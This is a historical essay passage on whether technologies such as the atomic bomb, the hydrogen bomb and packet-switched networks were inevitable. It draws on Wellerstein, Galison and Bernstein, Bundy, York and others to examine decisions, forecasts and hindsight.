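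Kelly, who discusses Moore's law at length in his 2010 book, did not think that industry targets explained everything. He pointed to figures from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which computing had been getting exponentially cheaper since the early twentieth century, long before anyone had a target to meet. Physics also mattered, because transistors work better in several ways as they shrink, regardless of any schedule. The earlier trend is good evidence that computing would have become much cheaper without Moore. It is weaker evidence that the regular two-year rhythm would have occurred without him, since the industry spent a great deal of money and planning to maintain it. The international roadmap ended in 2016, by which time only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

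## Whether the atomic bomb was inevitable

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as a fair test of technological determinism, because countries have no substitute for them. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. In *Manhattan Project* (2019), an encyclopedia entry on the wartime programme that built the bombs, the historian Alex Wellerstein observes that many accounts make the project's success seem inevitable because their writers know how it ended. The people working on it were acutely aware that it might fail.

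### The case that somebody would have built it

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms can split when neutrons strike them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained the process, which Frisch called fission. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms, so physicists could now imagine a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb.

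According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before news of fission spread in January 1939. Within about a week of that news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published an important measurement in April and applied for a patent on a uranium explosive in May. By early 1940, Wellerstein writes, scientists in France, Germany, Britain and the United States had asked their governments to support research on military uses of fission. Scientists in Japan did the same in 1941, and scientists in the Soviet Union did so in 1942.

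The determinist can therefore argue that no single person or country was indispensable. The physics had been published, several industrial powers understood that it might make a bomb possible, and each had reason to fear that an enemy would build one first. On this view, if Roosevelt had refused to pay for a bomb, another government would have built one sooner or later.

This is strong evidence that many people would think of a bomb, but thinking of one took very few resources. Ord counts five powers that tried, yet Japan's programme had about 100 researchers and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, while the Manhattan Project employed over 125,000 people at its peak. The programmes were also not independent, since they all drew on the same published discovery and developed during the same war.

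Even the timing of that discovery was partly luck. Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and the chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year, but few people took notice. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Big Science* that when the news came, many physicists felt they had overlooked the obvious. If someone had followed up Noddack's suggestion, governments would have had about five years before the war to consider what fission could do.

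### The slow start in the United States

Popular accounts of the American bomb often begin with a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Wellerstein thinks official histories have exaggerated the letter's importance, partly because Einstein's name made the project easier to defend. The letter did not ask Roosevelt to build a bomb, and he responded by setting up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards.

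Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's first published history of the project, that the committee's first report, in November 1939, mentioned a bomb as a possibility. But the first government payment, in February 1940, was only $6,000, according to Gosling's later official history, *The Manhattan Project* (1999). Wellerstein puts all US government spending on fission from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million, an amount the Army spent on the project every six days in 1944.

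In April 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, had to decide whether to push ahead with atomic research or suspend it until after the war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's advisers, doubted that a bomb was coming soon and wanted to save money and scientists for projects such as radar. Wellerstein suggests that the two men hesitated because they understood the difficulties well, especially that of separating the rare form of uranium a bomb would need.

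Bush asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences for advice three times that year. In May it saw a slim chance of a weapon, but no chance of one before 1945. It recommended $350,000 for six more months of research. In July it gave essentially the same answer. In the autumn it reported that, with enough effort, a bomb was virtually certain within several years and would cost $133 million.

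Between reports, Bush had added engineers and chemists to the committee and narrowed its question to whether anyone could engineer a bomb. Encouraging results had also arrived from Britain. A short history would make the experts look confident all along if it quoted only the last report, or shortsighted if it quoted only the first.

### The British calculation and Oliphant's visit

The British results began with a memorandum that Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazism, wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. It described a "super-bomb" and estimated that it would need far less of the rare uranium isotope than physicists had assumed. According to *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the project, this made a bomb a possibility, however remote. The memorandum led the government to set up the MAUD Committee to investigate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls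 memorandum*, the two men could not be members because they were refugees, but they served as consultants.

Their estimate was also far too low, although *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the underlying analysis sound. Wellerstein adds that the Germans' estimate was more accurate. The optimistic error may therefore have helped start the Allied project, but a correct figure might not have stopped it. When the American committee reported that autumn, it still thought a powerful bomb feasible, even though its highest estimate was fifty times its lowest.

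In the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. According to Ord, Briggs filed away his copy of the committee's report without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both pressed for action.

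Gosling writes that Bush and Conant had already received a draft of the report in July, so Oliphant's visit may have sped up a decision that was coming anyway. By September Conant had changed his mind. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

### Roosevelt's approval

On 9 October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace about the British findings, stressing how uncertain they were. Roosevelt let him find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not start production. Bush sent Roosevelt the committee's final report in November. Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten note, which the US Department of Energy reproduces in *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. He wrote "OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

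Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on 28 December 1942, apparently without consulting any outside body. Bush had avoided asking Congress for money by moving the project into the Army's enormous budget. Wellerstein can easily imagine that a more ordinary process, with more people involved, would have delayed or prevented the project. The Academy did review the science, and a small policy group included the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff. But hardly anyone outside that circle could ask whether the country had better uses for the money and labour.

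In 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant recommended an all-out effort to build the bomb at a cost of $400 million. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, and some 500,000 people worked on it at one time or another, almost 1 per cent of the American civilian labour force. Nobody can know whether Roosevelt would have approved the project if he had known its true cost in advance, though his government did spend about $3 billion on the B-29 bomber.

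Gosling, by contrast, calls the same decision, Roosevelt's approval in December 1942, "inevitable in light of numerous earlier ones" in a chapter reprinted on the website Atomic Archive. By then the country was at war, the Army was involved and the President had repeatedly encouraged Bush, so approval was very likely. Wellerstein could accept this, because he is asking how likely the bomb was before those commitments existed. But Gosling also says the approval stemmed logically from Roosevelt's first tentative decisions in late 1939. Those decisions led to a committee and $6,000, and as late as April 1941 Bush could still have suspended the work.

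### How close the project came to missing the war

Wellerstein calls the development of nuclear weapons during the war "an unexpected and improbable outcome". The project had produced only three bombs by the summer of 1945. He argues that a few more months' delay could easily have left it with none before an American invasion of Japan or some other end to the war.

Such a delay could have happened at several points. The first Army officer in charge made so little progress that Bush asked for a more aggressive replacement and got Leslie Groves, whom some historians consider the project's most indispensable person. In the summer of 1944 scientists discovered that their planned bomb design would not work with plutonium, an artificial element to which Groves had already committed more than $500 million. The Los Alamos laboratory reorganised within two weeks to work on a much harder design, which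 succeeded a year later.

No country has since built its first atomic bomb faster than the United States did, although none had the same combination of money, labour and wartime priority. The Manhattan Project might have finished even earlier if the Uranium Committee had moved faster. The forecasts made once the work was under way were fairly good. In June 1942 Bush and Conant expected bombs by 1944, and in December they expected six in the first half of 1945. The first was ready in July 1945.

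Calling the bomb "improbable" is also a judgement made in hindsight. One success among five very unequal programmes gives no usable probability, and a historian tired of hearing that the bomb was inevitable might overcorrect. Wellerstein's claim is most convincing for the period before the autumn of 1941, because the documents show the people in charge seriously considering other choices. He doesn't mean it as a criticism of what they chose. He explains in a 2015 blog post, *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings*, that he looks for contingency to remove the "set in stone" quality of stories about the bomb.

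### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for the American effort. Some refugee scientists believed that Germany had a two-year lead and might have a weapon by 1942 or 1943, according to the Nuclear Museum. But the German army reviewed its uranium research in early 1942 and decided against a major weapons programme, at about the time the Americans were committing to one.

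Wellerstein, who relies on the historian Mark Walker's archival work, sees this as a judgement about resources. The Germans thought a bomb was technically feasible but too expensive, risky and slow to matter in a war they expected to win soon. Popp and colleagues emphasise a military reason. In December 1941, as the Russian campaign deteriorated, researchers were ordered to stop any work that would not produce results in time for the war, and a bomb needed years of development.

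Popp and colleagues disagree more sharply with Walker about what the German scientists knew. They argue that Germany never had an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so its officials had no sound basis for a decision. The army's report of February 1942 described plutonium's prospects favourably in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters, based on 140 secret reports, showed that nobody had pursued them. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, the programme's intellectual leader, had devoted half a page of a 42-page report on reactors to a nuclear explosive. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, and so did not fail at one.

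Popp and colleagues say that Heisenberg had not tried to calculate how much fuel a bomb would need. This is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's remark that the Germans estimated the amount better than Frisch and Peierls did, though both could be right if the estimate came from someone else or was a rough guess. The dispute is also partly about words. Walker wrote in his 2024 book that whether the German physicists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. They did not attempt the huge industrial effort it required, but in his view they worked as hard as they could with what they had, a claim that Popp and colleagues deny.

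Ignorance and a judgement about resources may both have contributed to the German army's lack of interest in a bomb. Officials who know roughly that a weapon would take years may see no reason to ask for a detailed design, and without one they can't discover that it might be easier than they think. Popp and colleagues themselves find the army's lack of interest reasonable, because they think even an aggressive programme begun in mid-1940 would have had very little chance of producing a few bombs in time. Calling Germany the loser of a race for the bomb makes the army's decision look like a blunder mainly because the Americans succeeded.

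The race looked more real from the Allied side. Peierls followed German physics journals in the first years of the war and found them reassuring, because leading physicists were still publishing on other subjects. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noticed a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. These reassuring signs look decisive now that we know there was no German bomb, but Popp and colleagues say that no prudent intelligence officer would have relied on them.

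### Farm Hall

In 1945 the British interned ten German scientists, including Hahn and Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August the scientists learned from the news of Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. The transcripts, released in 1992, show that within hours they were explaining their own past to one another.

At Farm Hall, Heisenberg at first doubted the news of Hiroshima. He claimed that he "always knew" how a bomb could work in principle, but did not say when he had realised it. Popp and colleagues find no wartime German work on the process he described and regard the transcripts as evidence of almost unbelievable ignorance. Walker attributes Heisenberg's mistakes there to a "temporary confusion". About a week later, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture that got much of the physics right. He may have been recovering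 something he once knew, or working it out for the first time with the great advantage of knowing that a solution existed.

Psychologists would expect someone with hindsight bias to say "I always knew", but Heisenberg's case is weaker evidence than a memory experiment. The wartime reports are the closest thing to a recorded forecast, and he could have known something without putting it in a report. He also had a reputation to protect, so he may have been exaggerating knowingly.

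On the evening of the news, his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had not built a bomb because the physicists had not wanted to, on principle. Hahn replied that he did not believe this, though he was thankful they had not succeeded. There is some evidence of reluctance to help the army. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker blocked plans to bring a particle accelerator from occupied Copenhagen to Germany, where it would have been useful for studying plutonium, but they may have done so to protect colleagues in Denmark. Popp and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know why German physicists showed so little interest in how a bomb would work.

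Together, the two explanations made a programme that had barely considered a bomb look like one that could have built it but chose not to. Like the disappointed supporters of Leipzig's Olympic bid, the scientists had reasons to prefer some accounts of the past to others. But for the scientists, historians have recordings that show these accounts taking shape and Hahn rejecting one of them at once.

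### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, Americans wanted to know how long it would take the Soviet Union to build a bomb. This should have been an unusually easy forecast, since it concerned one country and a device that the Americans already understood. Several of the answers appear in an essay by the historian Michael Gordin, *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
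|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

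The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than a year earlier, the CIA's estimate of the "probable" date was still nearly four years too late. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb for a long time to come, and admitted in 1954 that this was "a bad guess".

People with more secret information tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew better than anyone how much industry a bomb required, and he knew that the Americans and their allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Gordin says that the obstacles Groves identified did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But Groves didn't foresee how far Stalin would go in forcing a ruined economy to serve the project, and he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies who had supplied details of the American work. Many physicists made more accurate predictions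 because they thought mainly about the physics, which the Soviet scientists did master quickly. Ranking the forecasters by their errors alone would therefore give the physicists too much credit for their reasoning.

Many of the forecasts also left unclear whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile that could reach American cities. This made it easy to agree on "five years" while expecting different things, and to keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

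The Soviet bomb, built four years after the American one, shows that a determined state could follow the United States. It is weaker evidence that some state would have built the first bomb, because the Soviet Union already knew that a bomb would work, had stolen information about how to build one, and faced a rival that had one. In hindsight, the Soviet success may still seem like further proof that the technology was bound to arrive.

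### Ever, by 1945, and first in the United States

It is hard to deny that somebody would eventually have built an atomic bomb. The basic physics was public by the spring of 1939, and fission was attractive as a source of power, so research would probably have continued in peacetime. Reactors built for power would have made a weapons programme cheaper and less risky. Without the war, a first bomb in the 1950s or 1960s seems plausible, but this is a guess.

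A bomb by 1945 was much less certain. In 1939 it still depended on a long series of decisions that nobody had made, and even in early 1941 the American programme might have stopped. By the end of 1942 a bomb in 1945 was a reasonable forecast, though a risky one.

If any country was going to have a bomb by 1945, it was almost certainly the United States. Frisch and Peierls had thought the effort feasible for the United States or Germany but very risky for wartime Britain, and Germany did not attempt it. If the war had ended without a bomb, another country might have built the first one. Britain had led in theoretical work until 1941, and Steven Shapin, reviewing Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* in the London Review of Books, calls Farmelo's explanations of why it lost that lead "massively contingent". Much depended on how Churchill got on with particular scientific advisers. The Soviet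 Union also had capable physicists, but without an American bomb to copy and fear, Stalin might have kept their programme small for years.

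## Whether the hydrogen bomb was inevitable

In October 1949 a committee of scientists formally advised the US government not to build a hydrogen bomb. Historians of the atomic bomb have no document like it, because hardly any scientist questioned that weapon before Germany's defeat. The hydrogen bomb's opponents wrote down their expectations three years before the first test, so historians can compare those expectations with what people later said about the opponents.

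A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and physicists realised early that its power would have no fixed upper limit. They had discussed such a bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez pressed for a crash programme to build it. Lewis Strauss supported them from inside the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The Commission asked its scientific advisers what to do.

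### The advice of October 1949

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on the last weekend of October, with Oppenheimer as chair. None endorsed giving the Super high priority. They believed that a determined effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years", but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They couldn't say whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. They also objected that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so using it would mean exterminating civilians. In the same report, they called for more bomb material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield.

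The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that it "should never be produced". They feared it might become a weapon of genocide and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

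The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their opposition depend on what other countries did. They wanted President Truman to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The first American test came three years later, well within the committee's five-year estimate. Most of the members' objections assumed that the bomb would work, so the test's success does not refute their advice.

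### Scientists who changed their minds

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that most of the leading scientists changed sides over the hydrogen bomb at least once. Popular histories often describe two fixed camps, one led by Teller and the other by Oppenheimer. Galison and Bernstein blame this picture partly on historians' reliance on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing.

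| Scientist | Before Hiroshima | September 1945 | 1947–48 | October 1949 to January 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviet Union built one |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid little attention | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

Political events explain these changes better than technical ones do. Hiroshima turned several scientists against the Super, and the failure of talks on international control in late 1946 led some of them to support it again. The Soviet test then divided them. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the majority statement. He later attributed the change largely to Conant.

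The committee's members had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and Galison and Bernstein point out that they never explained in their report why they now wanted none. A historian who knows how bitter the dispute became could easily assume that Oppenheimer had held his position of 30 October for the previous four years.

### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Truman appointed a committee of three. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson favoured the bomb and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed it, which left Secretary of State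 Dean Acheson with the deciding vote. Acheson could not see how anyone would persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead, with Lilienthal reluctant, and Truman approved in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, writes that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

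Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his worries about Congress and his trust in Acheson. They also write that in December 1949 plans for the Super "seemed doomed on every front". Both descriptions could be accurate, because few of the bomb's opponents knew which way Truman was leaning. Some evidence from the time supports the claim of inevitability: after talking to Acheson that autumn, Oppenheimer apparently gave up hope of stopping the programme. But this shows only that Truman was very likely to order an attempt, not that the attempt would succeed.

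Writers disagree about whether espionage influenced Truman's decision. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, confessed in late January to spying for the Soviet Union. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2013), Truman learned of this just days before the meeting. Galison and Bernstein date the news to the day after his announcement, and Bundy also thinks it came too late to matter. The earlier date makes a neater story, in which a series of bad news leads Truman to pursue the bomb. The Fuchs case did help persuade him to sign a secret order on 10 March to prepare for production, before anyone knew how to make the weapon work.

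### The failed design and the idea of 1951

During 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction would die out in the design then favoured. Estimates of how many atomic bombs would have to be forgone to make each hydrogen bomb also rose sharply. In December 1949 Lee DuBridge, a member of the advisory committee, had estimated eight. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the Commission's new chairman, told Congress that the figure might be 100 or 150. A panel under Oppenheimer then judged the weapon unlikely within five years. Anyone reviewing the committee's 1949 advice at that point would have thought it too optimistic about the bomb.

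Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a new approach that removed many of the obstacles at once. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device the size of a house, and in March 1954 it tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, with over a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon of a different type, which had about 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017). In November 1955 it tested a bomb based on its own equivalent of the Teller–Ulam idea.

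Scientists were arguing about whether the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb had been inevitable even before the first test. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that it came from "a series of accidents", and that the results of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist except Teller to give up. Teller thought the idea had developed naturally from earlier work, which implied that a bigger effort could have produced it years sooner. Each view suited its author's side in the dispute over Oppenheimer. Teller's critics praised his brilliance and Teller played it down, because if the idea was a stroke of genius, Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb had caused little delay.

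The Soviet programme provides a partial test. German Goncharov, who took part in some of the work, reconstructed it from Russian archives in *The Race Accelerates* (1996). Soviet scientists found the equivalent idea in March and April 1954, after years spent partly on a design much like the one the Americans had abandoned. This second discovery only weakly supports Teller's view, because it came three years after the American one, and the powerful American test of March 1954 had just convinced the Soviet scientists that an effective method existed.

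### Reading the advice after the success

Speaking about the new design at his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. This helps to explain why he accepted the programme in 1951, but it doesn't fit what happened in 1949. He and his colleagues argued then about what to do with the bomb before anyone had succeeded, and opposed it even though they thought it would probably work.

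The hearing followed a November 1953 letter in which William Borden, a former congressional aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Under questioning, Oppenheimer recalled that the committee had made clear its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". The government's lawyer then quoted the statement that the bomb should never be produced. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash version of it.

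His recollection was milder than the document, as one might expect from someone who now knew that the bomb worked and that the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon. But he also had an obvious motive to soften what the document said, and some grounds for it in the text. The majority had written that the world would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes", which left room for a later change of policy.

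Teller testified at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, which the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew that June. He said that if Oppenheimer had given the hydrogen bomb his moral support in 1945, the United States could have had it about four years earlier. This assumes that with more scientists working on the problem, someone would soon have found the Teller-Ulam design of 1951, but Bethe denied that this would have happened.

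The bomb's success probably made it easier to portray the advice of 1949 as obstruction, but suspicion of Oppenheimer predated it. In February 1951, a month before Teller and Ulam reported their idea, Strauss told Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. All eight hostile witnesses had supported the bomb in 1949, but so had six people who spoke or wrote in Oppenheimer's defence.

In 1975 the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the committee's newly declassified report for Scientific American. The summary printed with his article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the committee's opposition to the bomb as apparently "basically correct". Like Oppenheimer's accusers, York relied on outcomes, especially the long wait before the Soviet test of 1955. He had a better reason to do so, because the date of that test is evidence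 of how much danger the United States would have faced by waiting.

### The argument for a missed chance

Bundy proposed an alternative that nobody had put to Truman, a ban on thermonuclear tests. Together with York's analysis of the risks, his case runs roughly as follows:

1. In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, and nobody could be sure of having one without testing it.
2. The United States could detect a large Soviet test from outside Soviet territory.
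3. A test ban would therefore not have needed the inspections that Stalin refused to allow.
4. If Stalin had rejected the ban or broken it, the United States could have caught up, and its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.
5. There was at least a small chance that he would have agreed and kept to the ban.
6. So the United States should have proposed one before the first test, while there was still something to prevent.

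Bundy admits to "some help from hindsight". By 1982 his readers had lived for almost twenty years with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which made a test ban seem a more obvious idea than it had been in 1949. But Fermi and Rabi had recommended something close to it, so Bundy did not invent it afterwards. Fermi testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush tried to stop the first test for the same reason. Bundy was the panel's secretary, so he was also defending a cause he had once worked for.

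The first two premises are fairly secure. American aircraft had detected the Soviet test of 1949, and the Soviet record confirms that neither side had a workable design for a bomb of unlimited power. David Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), concludes from Goncharov's research that Fuchs's information did not supply one. Defining the terms of a ban would still have been difficult. The weapon the Soviet Union tested in 1953 was far less powerful than the Super that Fermi and Rabi had in mind, so their pledge might not have covered it. Bundy's version might have covered it, but could also have prohibited an American test in May 1951 that the advisory committee strongly favoured.

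The fourth premise depends on how quickly the United States could have caught up. York assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint. In his worst plausible case, it would still have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in late 1955. In the case he thought most probable, without American tests to learn from, it would not have done so until 1957 or 1958, after the first American test of such a bomb. He concluded that the United States would have had enough time even if it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 before starting work.

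This is hard to reconcile with Bethe's view that the crucial idea was an accident, because the timing of an accident can't be planned. Bundy's version fits that view better, since his ban would have allowed theoretical work, and Teller and Ulam had their idea on paper. Bundy objects to York on different grounds, arguing that no president could have survived politically if he had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to take the lead. He thinks Truman was right on the choice actually put to him.

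### Whether Stalin would have held back

Bundy wrote in 1982 that there was no evidence of Soviet hesitation, but archival evidence has since complicated that claim. Goncharov found that by mid-1949 Soviet officials had recommendations for organising work on a superbomb, but made no new decisions until Truman's announcement. Within four days of the announcement, a special committee took up the matter, and on 26 February 1950 the government resolved to build the weapon. Holloway adds that later American tests also made the Soviet effort more urgent.

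American restraint would not necessarily have produced Soviet restraint, because Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb arose partly independently. In *Thermonuclear Milestones*, Goncharov quotes a memorandum of September 1945 in which the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using an atomic bomb to start fusion. By 1949 Andrei Sakharov had devised the basis of the weapon tested in 1953. Without Truman's announcement the work might have gone more slowly, but the scientists would still have had the idea, and Stalin would still have had reasons to want the bomb.

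Sakharov argued in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on either way. Holloway is also doubtful. According to the bookseller Amok Dispatch, he refers in *Stalin and the Bomb* to Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". These are informed judgements, but nobody made Stalin an offer of restraint, so neither man could observe his response. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950, with no part in such decisions, and he wrote decades later, knowing how the arms race had gone.

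Their doubts weaken the fifth premise more than the fourth. York gave Soviet agreement much less than an even chance, but argued that the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk. Someone who agrees with Sakharov about Stalin can therefore still think the offer was worth making, unless the chance of agreement was practically zero. The Soviet files can show when officials acted and what their scientists knew, but not how likely agreement was.

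If Stalin would have pursued a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did, some kind of Soviet thermonuclear weapon was likely during the 1950s, and an American one would almost certainly have followed. An American test as early as 1952 was much less certain, because at the end of 1950 American scientists still had no design they could expect to work.

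## Origin myths and lost alternatives in the history of the internet

Unlike the American bombs, which came out of programmes set up to build them, the internet grew out of several projects with different aims. Writers therefore have more freedom to choose where its story begins, and many begin with nuclear war. In the popular version, the US Defense Department built the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet developed, so that commanders could still communicate after a Soviet attack. This is an origin myth, a founding story that credits a later result to a single early intention. In a 2001 interview with Wired, Paul Baran, the engineer whose work gave rise to the myth, agreed that it was wrong.

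### Baran's network and the ARPANET

In 1959, Baran joined RAND, a research institute that the US Air Force had founded. Baran (2002) explains in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* that the long-distance telephone system depended on a few switching centres. RAND's simulations showed that an attack on American missiles and bombers would put the telephone system out of action even if nobody aimed at it. Baran wanted a network that would survive, so that leaders would feel less pressure to fire at the first warning.

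He proposed a network shaped like a fishnet, with no centre, using the method now known as packet switching. Telephone exchanges of the time connected a line between two callers and kept it open until they hung up, even when neither was speaking. In packet switching, a computer cuts a message into short blocks and labels each with an address and a number. Each switch stores a block for a fraction of a second, then forwards it on whichever suitable line is free. Blocks from one message may take different routes, and the receiving end puts them back in order. The method has two separate advantages. Traffic can flow around damage, and many users can share a line that any one of them would leave idle most of the time.

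The ARPANET's builders mainly wanted the second advantage. The network belonged to ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Robert Taylor, an official there, had several terminals, each connected to a different computer, and wanted one network that would reach all the computers. Larry Roberts managed the project, and the first sites went online in 1969. Cerf (2009) reports in *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability* that Roberts confirmed the network's purpose was resource sharing, letting researchers use one another's computers.

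The ARPANET's wiring supports him. Baran assigned a redundancy of 1 to a network with barely enough links to connect all its points, and 2 to a network with twice as many links. He found that networks became extremely robust under attack at a redundancy of about 3, while 1.5 was more than enough if the only danger was ordinary breakdown. ARPANET switches typically had lines to two or three others, which is a redundancy of only 1 to 1.5 because each line joins two switches. A contributor to an internet history mailing list who signs himself Steve (2019) asked Roberts about nuclear survival in 2017. Roberts replied that he would have had to connect each switch to four others.

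The myth still has some basis. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the internet's basic protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) in the 1970s, with military command in mind. Cerf (2019), in *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, says that survivability was then "back on the table". He later tested it by putting radios in Strategic Air Command aircraft, breaking up the ARPANET and using the radios to rejoin the pieces. Survival was therefore an aim of Baran's plan and of the later internet, but not of the ARPANET, which was built between them. Cosell (2019), a programmer who had worked on the ARPANET, suggests in the same discussion that once the Defense Department was paying, Baran's story was easier to understand.

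Nobody built Baran's network. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, refused to, even with Air Force money. The Defense Department then gave the job to its own communications agency, whose staff Baran thought did not understand digital technology. In early 1966 he told a friend who worked on military command systems that the project would fail, and the funding stopped. (Cerf remembers this slightly differently, with the agency rejecting the plan.) Baran feared that after a botched attempt people would say for ten years that the idea had been tried and didn't work. Yet in the later Wired interview, he said that the ARPANET's early growth had made it "obvious what was going to happen", and called the result "the inevitable".

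### Who invented packet switching

Donald Davies, a computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had the same idea in November 1965 without knowing of Baran's work. In *Interview of Donald Davies* (Pelkey, 2010), a conversation recorded in 1988, he describes working it out at his dining table during a two-day seminar. Several visitors had complained about hour-long telephone calls that carried hardly any data. Davies wanted to make such connections cheaper and more efficient, and was not thinking about nuclear war. At first he worried that storing messages along the way would make them too slow, but he calculated on the back of an envelope that the delay would hardly matter with short messages and fast lines.

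Baran and Davies even chose the same speed, about 1.5 million bits per second, and the same packet length, 1,024 bits. Shared technology explains part of the resemblance, as it does with other simultaneous inventions. Both took the speed from a new kind of digital telephone line, and 1,024 is a round number in binary.

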